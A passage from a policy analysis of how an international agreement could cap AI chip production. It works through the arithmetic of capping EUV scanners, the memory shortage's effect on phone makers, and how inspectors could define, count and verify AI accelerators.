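AI output in gigawatts a year = (AI's share of scanner time × number of scanners) / 3.5

The agreement sets the number of scanners. Chipmakers and their customers set AI's share, unless a government intervenes.

### Two caps worked through

Patel expected American data centers to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that would take 70 scanners, or 22 percent of the 314 that ASML counted that spring. This estimate of AI's share is rough, because other countries also bought chips and many of the chips were older models than Rubin, but it suggests that most EUV scanners were printing chips for other uses.

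If an agreement froze the fleet at 314 scanners and all scanner time went to AI chips, the fleet could make about 90 gigawatts of them a year. The 700 scanners that Patel forecasts for 2030 could make 200 gigawatts a year. A freeze would therefore cut maximum output by more than half compared with his forecast, but would still allow more than four times the output of 2026.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. That would take 182 scanners. A fleet of 700 would have 518 left for all other chips, about twice as many as in 2026. A fleet of 314 would have 132 left, a little over half as many as in 2026. Altman could reach his goal with either fleet, but the freeze would leave fewer scanners for everyone else.

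In the second case, the agreement tries to limit AI to 20 gigawatts a year only by capping the number of scanners. If AI buyers outbid everyone else, the agreement can let only 70 scanners run and must idle the other 244. If it idled just 100, AI could still use 70 scanners, and the makers of other chips would lose 100 of their 244. The cap would start to restrict AI only after phones, PCs and ordinary memory had lost all their scanners.

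| Case (arithmetic from Patel's figures) | Scanners running | AI output, gigawatts a year | Scanners used for AI | Scanners left for other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, roughly | 314 | 20 | 70 | 244 |
| Fleet frozen, Altman's goal met | 314 | 52 | 182 | 132 |
| Fleet frozen, AI takes everything | 314 | 90 | 314 | 0 |
| Patel's forecast for 2030, Altman's goal met | 700 | 52 | 182 | 518 |
| AI held to 20 gigawatts by scanner count alone | 70 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

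An imprecise cap can thus fail to limit AI until it has displaced other products. This is worse than collateral damage alone, because the cap cuts other products first and may never limit AI. The severity depends on how much scanner time AI buyers can get. If they could never get more than half, a cap of 140 scanners would hold them to 20 gigawatts. If every customer had to accept the same percentage cut, AI output would fall as soon as the first scanner stopped.

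### Why the ceiling is only approximate

AI chip production probably could not use all 314 scanners, however much AI buyers paid. A logic fab can't switch to memory quickly, or the reverse, because the two need different tools besides scanners. Each gigawatt takes about two scanners in logic fabs and 1.3 in memory fabs, if the split of passes above is right. If 80 of the 314 scanners were in memory fabs, those 80 could support only about 60 gigawatts, and some of the logic scanners would have no accelerators to print. The 90-gigawatt figure is therefore an upper limit.

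Several other things would increase the amount of AI computing. Newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. Patel puts the gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations at about 20 times for two large Chinese models running at a fairly high speed, although both use the same generation of manufacturing process. Better links between chips account for much of the difference. A scanner cap would not stop such design improvements, and it would give chip designers a stronger reason to look for them.

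Memory may also need less EUV in the future. Memory makers hope to build cells in vertical layers around the end of the decade, which would produce many more bits per EUV pass. If memory needed half as many passes, a gigawatt of AI chips would take about 1.6 million passes instead of 2 million, so the same scanners could make a quarter more AI chips.

Chipmakers outside China could also go back to 7-nanometre processes, which don't need EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested that old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts this way. Dylan Patel doubted it. Smaller and slower chips have to pass more data between one another, which takes time and power, so the loss in performance is much greater than their arithmetic speeds suggest. He still thought it could happen if compute became valuable enough, and a tight scanner cap would make compute more valuable.

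### Who lost in the memory shortage

The argument so far assumes that AI buyers outbid others, and they can afford to. Patel puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $50 billion, whereas the 3.5 scanners needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion and can make chips for another gigawatt the following year. He also says that AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that costs its owner about $1.40 an hour. A scanner cap would raise the price of compute, but these buyers might pay the higher price.

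The computer memory shortage that began in 2025 is the closest thing to a test of how a scanner cap would affect AI and other chips. Phones and PCs hold running programs in a kind of memory called DRAM. HBM is also made of DRAM, so memory makers can shift production from ordinary memory to HBM. Each gigabyte of HBM uses wafers that could have made three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory.

DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes most of the rise to manufacturers moving production to HBM. By October 2026, phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350 percent in a year, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. IDC found that phone makers shipped 255 million phones in the third quarter, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier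 and the steepest fall it has recorded.

In its December 2 forecast, IDC estimates that AI orders and multiyear contracts take up about half of the memory makers' capacity. It expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027. PC shipments would drop to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that the memory makers' revenue should grow four- to fivefold in 2026, and that they will give AI and servers priority even for the new capacity due in 2028, because those customers bring higher margins.

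Within the phone market, sales fell more for cheaper phones. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027. Android phones account for about nine tenths of the decline expected that year, while iPhone shipments are expected to fall by only 2.8 percent. Xiaomi, a Chinese company that sells many cheap phones, shipped 29 percent fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 and raised its average price by 40 percent, according to the Russian news site 72news, citing the South China Morning Post.

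Apple, by contrast, reportedly agreed to pay Samsung twice as much as before for the iPhone 17's memory. MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026) says Apple has wider profit margins to absorb such costs and can secure supply more easily. An iPhone contains about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, and Patel says the price of that much memory rose from around $50 to about $150 by March. An extra $100 is much easier to absorb on a $1,000 phone than a much smaller increase is on a $150 phone.

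AI buyers therefore far outbid the makers of cheap phones but did not drive out the makers of expensive ones. A scanner cap would probably have a similar effect. AI's share of scanner time would rise quickly at first, as the lowest bidders dropped out, and then more slowly as AI companies had to compete with Apple and the makers of server processors. AI companies would not want to take all the capacity used for server processors, because data centers need those too.

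Poorer countries would lose the most. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall 20 percent in the Middle East and Africa but 3 percent in the United States (Bez Kabli (2026), *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*). American buyers choose more expensive phones and often pay for them in instalments through their carrier. In February, IDC warned that phones under $100, a market of 171 million phones a year, would become "permanently uneconomical" (Lamba (2026), *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*). For many people who buy these phones, the only alternative is a used phone or no phone.

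The phone industry's revenue barely reflects this loss. IDC expects revenue to grow 1.9 percent in 2027, to $650 billion, because the phones still being sold cost so much more. Governments would badly underestimate the burden of a cap if they measured it by the sales of the affected industries.

The memory shortage also affected other products. It raised the prices of graphics cards and storage drives, and Sony was reportedly considering delaying its next PlayStation until 2028 or 2029 (Kundu, 2026, *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*). Shipments of phone processors were projected to fall by nearly 20 percent in 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*). A phone needs both memory and a processor, so a company that can't get enough of one orders less of the other. Some of the scanner time that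 phone companies give up this way goes to AI chips without AI companies having to bid for it.

### How far the comparison holds

IDC (2026) wrote in May that the memory shortage was still the main cause of the decline but no longer the only one. By December, IDC also blamed the price of other components and a weaker economy. Some people also put off buying a phone because their old one still worked.

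The forecasts have been unstable too. In February, IDC expected phone shipments to recover by 2 percent in 2027, but it now expects them to fall by 12.6 percent. Its rival Counterpoint expects a drop of only 6 percent that year. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave IDC's August forecast for 2026, which IDC has since softened to a 14 percent drop. In March, Patel said that phone sales might fall to 800 million in 2026, which was much too low. But the figures for 2026 rest largely on phones that manufacturers have already shipped, and those alone show a very large loss.

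A scanner cap could be harsher than this shortage, during which the supply of memory was still growing. The Japanese trade site Atmarkit reported that, at the end of 2025, IDC expected DRAM supply to rise by 16 percent in 2026. Phone makers still lost out because AI companies bought more than the increase. If the scanner fleet were frozen, supply would grow much less, and if the fleet shrank, supply would not grow at all.

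In other ways a scanner cap could be milder for buyers of cheap phones. Many of those phones use older processors that fabs print without EUV. Memory makers can also produce ordinary DRAM with DUV scanners, though they get fewer bits from each wafer. A scanner cap would more directly affect recent processors for phones, PCs and servers, whose buyers are richer on average. If memory makers moved their EUV scanners to HBM and made everything else on older equipment, there might still be a fair supply of cheap but rather dated phones.

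### How TSMC divides its wafers

TSMC's behavior is better evidence about logic chips than the memory market is, and it gives less support to the idea that AI takes all the supply. Memory makers raised prices steeply, whereas Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising its own. TSMC earns more on AI chips than on phone chips, but it wants customers who will keep buying after a boom. Amazon, for example, designs both an ordinary server processor, Graviton, and an AI chip, Trainium. According to Patel, TSMC is more eager to supply wafers for Graviton because it expects steadier growth from server processors.

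AI chips have still gained a much larger share of advanced chip production. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, and his firm expects Nvidia alone to have more than 70 percent of them by 2027. Apple has been moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, where it had most of the output in 2026. Patel expects Apple's share of that output to fall to about half in 2027 and then drop sharply. Phone chips used to be the first products on a new process, but an AI chip will be the first on the next version of the 2-nanometre process.

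Patel expects TSMC to keep Apple as a customer but give it slightly less than it orders, and perhaps to demand payment in advance for new capacity, as AI companies already offer. This would displace older customers more slowly than an auction would. It works mainly through new capacity, most of which goes to AI while older customers keep roughly what they had. If the number of scanners were frozen, there would be little new capacity to hand out, and TSMC would have to take wafers away from some of its customers. We can't infer much from its past conduct about which ones it would choose.

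Patel was probably wrong to say that the phone and PC industries had no more capacity to give up to AI, though the easiest shifts were probably over. He also said that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, and by his own numbers AI used less than a quarter of the scanners. Phone makers have given up a good deal more since March. If he were right, AI's share could not rise much further, and a freeze would restrict AI almost immediately.

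### Contracts, rationing and the case for bearing the burden

Long-term contracts could protect other buyers for a while. A phone company that has already secured its wafers or memory will get them even if an AI company later offers more. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC in late 2025 for many more wafers for its own AI chips, but TSMC could add only perhaps 5 to 10 percent for 2026 because others had ordered earlier.

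But AI companies and their suppliers sign the longest contracts. Patel says that Apple's memory contracts run from three months to a year and that makers of cheaper phones mostly have none, while Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals. Some supply agreements now run to 2030 or 2031, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026). Bez Kabli, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that most makers of flash memory, which phones use for storage, had committed half of their 2027 capacity by December. Contracts would slow the squeeze in the first year of a cap, but after that they would tend to lock in AI's larger share.

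Governments could instead ration scanner time. If they reserved half of a frozen fleet for other chips, AI could get no more than 45 gigawatts a year. To hold AI to 20 gigawatts with all 314 scanners running, they would have to limit it to 22 percent of scanner time. But this rationing is in effect a product cap measured in scanner time, so someone would have to check which wafers were for AI, which a scanner cap was meant to avoid.

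A guaranteed minimum for other chips would be easier to supervise. If phone and PC makers had a right to the output of 100 scanners and didn't receive it, they would complain, so inspectors wouldn't have to find every violation themselves. AI would then have at most 214 scanners, enough for about 61 gigawatts. But an AI company could pay a phone maker to give up its wafers and keep quiet. A minimum that buyers couldn't sell or waive would prevent this, though it would waste some capacity when phone makers wanted less than their share.

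A supporter of the cap could also accept the burden and argue that if advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, lowering the risk is worth more expensive phones. The memory shortage already imposes much of that expense without making people safer, because AI has kept growing. This is a strong argument for a cap tight enough to limit AI, but not for a loose one, which would impose much of the same burden while leaving AI companies room to grow. A government that chose a middling number of scanners as a compromise might impose most of the burden and still fail to limit AI.

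The burden also affects whether the agreement lasts. Patel expects the memory shortage to make people hate AI more, because their phones and PCs get worse and more expensive. Under a scanner cap, people would direct some of that anger at the governments that signed the agreement. Phone makers, carmakers and countries with few data centers would have reason to lobby for a larger scanner fleet, even if they had no interest in AI. They would have much less reason to oppose a cap on accelerators alone.

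### Stopping deliveries and idling machines

A scanner cap can halt new scanners or cut the number already running, and the two work at very different speeds. A halt leaves every installed scanner running and blocks only those ASML would otherwise have added, which Patel put at about 80 in 2027. Those 80 would have raised the ceiling on AI output by 23 gigawatts a year.

Even that loss would take time to appear. ASML ships a scanner in parts on several planes, then needs many months to reassemble and test it at the customer's fab, so scanners shipped just before the halt would still be coming into use well into the following year. Patel also thought that fabs would be short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, until about 2028, and that scanners would become the main constraint only after that. ASML has since said that it can't meet all the demand in 2027 or 2028,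 so scanners may become scarce sooner than he expected.

Suppose AI output doubled every year from 20 gigawatts and AI buyers always got the scanners they wanted. This is a simplification, not a forecast, but it illustrates who would feel a halt first:

| Years after the halt | AI output, gigawatts a year | Scanners AI needs | Left for other chips with a halt | Left for other chips with 80 new scanners a year |
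|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70 | 244 | 244 |
| 1 | 40 | 140 | 174 | 254 |
| 2 | 80 | 280 | 34 | 194 |

For two years the halt would not limit AI, while other chips would lose almost all their scanner time. In the third year AI would reach the ceiling of 90 gigawatts. With continued deliveries it could have reached about 158, though that too would have left no scanners for other chips. In practice, Apple and other strong buyers would resist well before that point, so the halt would limit AI somewhat earlier and other chips would lose less. A halt still suits an agreement meant to prevent very large growth several years ahead, but it is a poor way to slow AI next year.

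Idling machines stops the printing the same day. Finished chips would still arrive for some months, because many wafers in the fabs would already have passed their last EUV step, but the flow would then fall. An agreement that needed a quick pause would have to idle machines, though this would be far more expensive. Early scanners cost about $150 million each, so the 244 idle machines in the second case would have cost at least $37 billion new, and probably much more. EUV accounts for only about 28 percent of the cost of a 3-nanometre wafer, so most of the money tied up in an idle fab would be in its other equipment and the building. Owners would want compensation, and a chipmaker that had lost most of its output might have trouble keeping its engineers.

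The parties could reduce the burden on other chips by choosing which scanners to idle. If they shut down the fabs that print most accelerators and left the others running, AI would lose more than its proportional share, at least for a time. Nvidia could not quickly move its designs to another fab, because preparing a chip for a different process takes more than a year. But the parties would have to know which fabs print the accelerators, and many of those fabs also make processors for phones, PCs and servers.

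## Capping AI accelerators: what to count and what inspectors must see

Unlike a cap on scanners, a cap on accelerators needs a definition that separates them from other chips and a count of each factory's output that rivals can trust.

### Which chips count

The most direct way to define an AI accelerator is by its speed. American export rules measure speed as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A treaty could set a threshold of, say, 4,000 and count every chip above it.

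A designer could then replace one chip of 16,000 with five of 3,200 and link them together. The five would lose some time passing data to each other, but none of them would count. Regulators have already dealt with several workarounds of this kind. The first American controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower links, the A800. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the link test with a test of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, so the test catches small dies with a lot of computing power. A designer can lower it by spreading the circuits over more silicon.

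Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory, which made it good at running trained models. By January 2026 the American tests also covered memory. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) sorts chips for licensing partly by whether their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

A treaty could avoid much of this chase by capping the total TPP of all chips instead of the number of chips above a threshold. It would still need a floor to exclude phone processors, but the floor could be low enough to make splitting a chip unattractive. A gigawatt of H100s, about a million chips, has a combined TPP of 16 billion, so an allowance equivalent to 20 gigawatts of H100s would be 320 billion. Faster chips would use up this allowance sooner, whereas a cap in gigawatts would let compute grow every year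 as designs improved.

A chip's rated speed also depends on settings that its maker can change. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card that slowed down when its owner mined cryptocurrency, and accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Inspectors should therefore rate a die by all the circuits printed on it, including any that the maker has only switched off in software.

The number of transistors is harder to disguise, because inspectors can estimate it from the area of the die and the manufacturing process. But it doesn't separate accelerators from other large chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, according to their makers. A designer could also stay under a limit of 30 billion by dividing an accelerator into several small dies. Inspectors would then have to add up the transistors on all the dies in a package, and the designer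 could respond by using more packages.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better marker. The M3 Max has none, and inspectors can see the stacks in an X-ray of the package without learning anything about the circuits. A designer could avoid this test by using the ordinary graphics memory found on gaming cards or by putting a lot of memory on the logic die itself, as the American company Groq does. Large models generally run less efficiently on such chips, but a tight cap would make them worth building. A company could also ship the package without HBM and have someone else add it later, which is one reason to consider counting the HBM itself.

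The parties could instead list the designs that count. A list would clearly cover the H100, but a designer could get around it by altering a few blocks of a listed chip and renaming it. A list of exemptions would work better. Every large die made on an advanced process would count as an accelerator unless its designer had shown inspectors that it was something else. Most designers of phone chips would not have to deal with inspectors, because their dies are small. Designers of server processors and network switches would need clearance, and the parties would have to negotiate over large gaming chips, which can do much of an accelerator's work.

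### The American foundry rule

The United States already uses a presumption of this kind in its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. When a fab or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they are controlled chips meant for data centers.

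The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists three ways to overcome the presumption. First, the chip's designer can be one that BIS has approved or that meets the rule's criteria for an "authorized" designer. Second, the fab can package the die itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attest to what the chip can do. Third, a packaging company that BIS has approved can package the die. All three require attestations and reports to BIS.

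The rule came after Huawei reportedly obtained more than 2 million logic dies from TSMC through front companies, even though TSMC could not lawfully supply it. That is more than the 1.6 million dies Huawei hoped to get in all of 2026. The transfers became public in October 2024, after analysts took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC-made die. A year earlier, BIS had given fabs a set of red flags to help them recognize restricted designs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

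An export control fails when a fab doesn't know who its real customer is. A cap on total output is less vulnerable to this because every die counts against the allowance, whoever buys it. If TSMC had been under such a cap and had counted all 2 million dies as accelerators, the front companies would have taken them from other customers without adding to the world's total. TSMC would still have had to recognize the dies as accelerators, and a customer who lies about its owners may also lie about what its chip is for. If dies were presumed to be accelerators based on their size and process, a lie about purpose would work only if inspectors accepted it.

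BIS tightened the presumption in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The rule took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Federal Register text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS says this lets the US government oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

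Fabs and packaging companies worldwide now need a licence to transfer certain chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a designer can't become authorized unless its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS favors. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers of such chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. South Korean companies expect losses too. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms had used the route through approved packagers to process foreign orders quickly. The US cut this route back to stop Chinese firms from buying through shell companies.

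These changes make the designer's identity matter more and the chip's properties matter less. That is sensible for an export control, but a cap needs to give more weight to the chip's properties than to its designer. The designers BIS trusts most, such as Nvidia, are responsible for most of the world's accelerators, so inspectors would have to count their chips first. BIS also relies largely on what companies attest and report, but China would hardly accept TSMC's or Nvidia's word for how many accelerators the American side had made.

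### Where to count

An accelerator passes through several stages at which inspectors could count it:

| Counting point | What inspectors see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Which designs a fab can print, and how large the dies are | How many wafers the fab prints |
| Wafer starts | How many blank wafers enter the line | What the fab prints on them, and how many dies work |
| Tested dies | How many dies pass | Working dies that the fab records as faulty |
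| Packages | Finished accelerators with their memory | Dies that go to an undeclared packaging plant |
| Servers | Accelerators in declared data centers | Accelerators that never reach one |

A register of masks would give the earliest warning of a new chip design, since a fab needs a complete set of masks before it can print the design, and the first chips follow months later. But each mask contains the full layout of one layer of the chip, and that layout is the designer's most valuable property. Inspectors could do their work with only the outline and size of the die.

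At the start of the line, inspectors can check the fab's figures against independent evidence, such as deliveries of blank wafers and scanner records. To find out which wafers carry accelerators, they could open a random sample of the closed pods used to move wafers and inspect the contents. A wafer with 60 large dies looks quite different to the naked eye from one with several hundred phone processors.

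Finished packages are the easiest to count inside the industry because each one is large and expensive and can carry a serial number, and few plants can assemble them. But counting only packages would have missed Huawei's purchases, because Huawei obtained bare dies from TSMC and had them packaged elsewhere. Inspectors would also have to track the dies after they leave the fab.

Counting chips in data centers reveals the least about how chips are made. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But they would rather track chips from the supply chain onward than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because many small data centers may soon be able to train a model together, so secret ones could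 be small.

Counting accelerators in data centers comes too late to prevent a breach of a production cap, but it can expose one. If inspectors found an accelerator whose serial number was missing from the factory's records, they would know that someone had made chips without declaring them.

### The material balance

Inspectors who count at two or more points can check whether the figures agree. Suppose a factory finishes 100,000 wafers in a year, each with room for 60 accelerator dies, for a total of 6 million possible dies. The factory declares that its yield, the share of dies that work, is 70 percent, but the real figure is 72 percent.

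| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Possible dies | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Working dies | 4,200,000 | 4,320,000 |
| Faulty dies | 1,800,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Working dies recorded as faulty | 0 | 120,000 |

The declared numbers add up, even though 120,000 working dies were removed as scrap. If each became a chip like the H100, they would fill a data center of about 120 megawatts. For comparison, Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened its Colossus data center in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which made it one of the largest in the world at the time.

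The hidden dies are about 3 percent of declared output, which would hardly affect an agreement meant to stop production from doubling every year. Hiding that many would seriously breach an agreement that allowed almost no new accelerators, but the factory would then be printing far fewer wafers, so two points of yield would hide far fewer dies.

Inspectors couldn't easily rule out a two-point error in reported yield by calculation. A common formula puts yield at e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die of 8 square centimetres, a yield of 70 percent implies 0.0446 defects per square centimetre and a yield of 72 percent implies 0.0411, a reduction of only about 8 percent. Fabs reduce defects by much more than that in the first months of a new process, so a cheat could misreport yield by the most when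 a new generation of chips appeared.

An agreement would have to define a working die by what it can still do, not by whether a company would sell it. Nvidia sells the main version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 processor blocks switched on, so a die with a few broken blocks can still become a full-price product. A die with 30 broken blocks falls short of that standard, but it could make a slower accelerator for a buyer with no better choice.

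Counting the scrap physically is more reliable. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, so inspectors can require the factory to present 60 dies from each one, sending some to packaging and the rest to a crusher while someone watches. The yield the factory claims then no longer matters. Inspectors must also count the stock. If a wafer spends three months in the fab, about 25,000 of the year's 100,000 wafers are inside at any moment, enough for 1.5 million dies. Companies also store finished dies for later packaging, and without a stock count they could move a surplus from one year's books to the next.

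Alternatively, the agreement could cap the number of wafers used for accelerators and ignore yield. The factory above would get an allowance of 100,000 wafers and could keep every working die. If its yield rose from 70 to 80 percent, it could lawfully make 4.8 million working dies instead of 4.2 million, or 14 percent more. That leakage is substantial, but it could not exceed 43 percent, the increase at a yield of 100 percent, which no fab achieves on such large dies. The parties could also lower the allowance as processes mature. Inspectors would have to see only how many wafers entered the line and what kind of die was on them.

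### What else inspectors would learn

Inspectors who count dies and scrap could calculate a fab's yield, which chipmakers guard closely because it determines what each chip costs. Wafer starts show which customers are expanding and when their next products will arrive. An experienced engineer on the factory floor could learn a lot from the order of the process steps and the choice of tools. Some fabs also make chips for weapons, and a military would not want a rival to know how many.

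Governments would also have strategic reasons to keep inspectors out. American inspectors at SMIC could learn which imported tools limit its production of Huawei's chips, and Washington could then restrict those tools. Chinese inspectors at TSMC could pick up the know-how that China's chipmakers lack. Either side might cooperate with inspections for a year and gain an advantage in the race that the agreement was supposed to slow.

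Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another rewards it for not doing so and withdraws the reward if it discovers a breach. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side could give, G is what the cheater gains if the attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of the attempt.

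The faster a state can gain an advantage by cheating, the larger the share of unfinished attempts its rival must be able to detect. With the invented values S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as inspectors would detect at least 22 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they must detect at least 63 percent.

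Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and the inspected state, foreseeing this, refuses inspection. When the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection can support a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, then in their model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

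One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq's obstruction looked like cheating, and inspectors denied access to part of a fab would likewise be unable to tell whether the country was cheating or protecting other secrets.

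Chipmaking only partly meets the conditions that Coe and Vaynman think make inspection easier. They note that a ban on producing fissile material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while weapons work is small and quick and could happen at many military bases. Advanced fabs resemble reactors in this respect. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be easier where civilian companies own the sites and little else of military value is nearby. This describes TSMC fairly well, but it fits the Chinese fabs that supply Huawei less well, because Beijing treats their progress as a matter of national security.

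Later research on arms control, which compared 24 kinds of weapons technology, divides the difficulty into two parts. The first is how hard it is to tell military from civilian versions of a technology, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. States have been able to manage either problem alone, but agreements almost always failed when a technology had both, as drones and cyber weapons do.

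AI accelerators seem to have both problems. The same chip can run a customer-service program or select military targets, and nobody could tell which by examining it. But a production cap limits accelerators for every purpose, so inspectors only have to distinguish accelerators from other chips. That is much easier, at least until designers start making them harder to tell apart. The second problem remains, because one advanced fab may serve phone makers, carmakers and arms manufacturers. It is smaller in a plant that assembles little besides accelerators, which is a reason to do as much of the counting as possible there. The same research left microprocessors and production equipment out of its comparison because they aren't weapons in themselves, but suggested that most of the technologies it left out would have both problems.

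### How to show inspectors less

Some of the information a fab wants to protect has nothing to do with the count. Under managed access, the host covers or removes sensitive items before a visit but gives inspectors enough access to answer their question by other means. A fab could put screens around its tools and hide the process settings, as long as inspectors could follow the wafer pods and choose which ones to open. It could also replace customers' names with code numbers, because inspectors who check total output, unlike export-control officers, don't need to know who is buying.

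Chain of custody means that inspectors can account for an item at every moment between two counts. A pod holds 25 wafers, so the 100,000 wafers in the example would fill 4,000 pods a year, or about 11 a day. Inspectors could seal each pod as it left the fab and check the seal when the pod reached the test house or packaging plant. Cameras at the exits and over the crusher could record when no inspector was present. Few of the cameras would need to show the production line.

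Sealed pods don't help if the fab has an exit that the inspectors don't know about. Hiding 120,000 working dies would also require testers who falsified results, a warehouse and a packaging plant, so many people would know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. These methods would probably work better in Taiwan or the United States than in China, where an employee who reported a breach would take a much greater risk.

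Inspectors from a neutral body could see more than rivals would let each other see. The body could recruit staff from countries without advanced chipmaking and tell the parties only whether total output was within the cap. It could also have one team count the good dies and another count the scrap, so that only a small office could calculate the yield. Reporting one total for several fabs would hide each fab's performance, but this would do little to protect TSMC, which makes almost all the advanced logic on its side.

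But the office that calculated the yield would be a very attractive target for spies, and its employees could later take jobs with chipmakers. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspection teams may include spies who recruit sources. The parties would also have to trust the neutral body's short statement that everything was in order, without seeing the evidence. The 2026 dispute over a possible missing EUV scanner in China suggests that even allies find this difficult.

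In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about such problems. They argue that every verification tool is imperfect but that several together can cover each other's weaknesses. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. For chipmaking, this would mean packaging accelerators in separate buildings, and perhaps printing them in separate fabs. A new fab would cost tens of billions of dollars, but a separate packaging hall would cost much less. The paper is mainly about checking how data centers use their chips, so its optimism may not apply to protecting a fab's secrets.

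None of these methods solves the political problem of Taiwan. China would want proof of what TSMC produces, but it claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most important factories. An international body would be more acceptable, though most such bodies exclude Taiwan from membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States, but those sites are much less valuable to their owner than TSMC's fabs are to TSMC.

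### Smuggling after sale

A production count would already include most smuggled AI accelerators, because they usually leave the factory openly, with an invoice. People often cite reports of smuggling as evidence that a limit on AI chips can't work, but these reports are evidence about how well chips can be tracked after a factory has sold them.

The Megaspeed affair is an example. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch, describes a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to the company, though this is a second-hand account of an allegation. Even if Megaspeed did pass chips on to China, it had first bought them from a supplier that knew how many it had sold.

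Chinese companies have often had no need to smuggle AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for American AI chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centers rented computing time to Chinese customers. According to the article, some chips probably also went on to China, but there was little reason to send them there when renting seemed to be legal.

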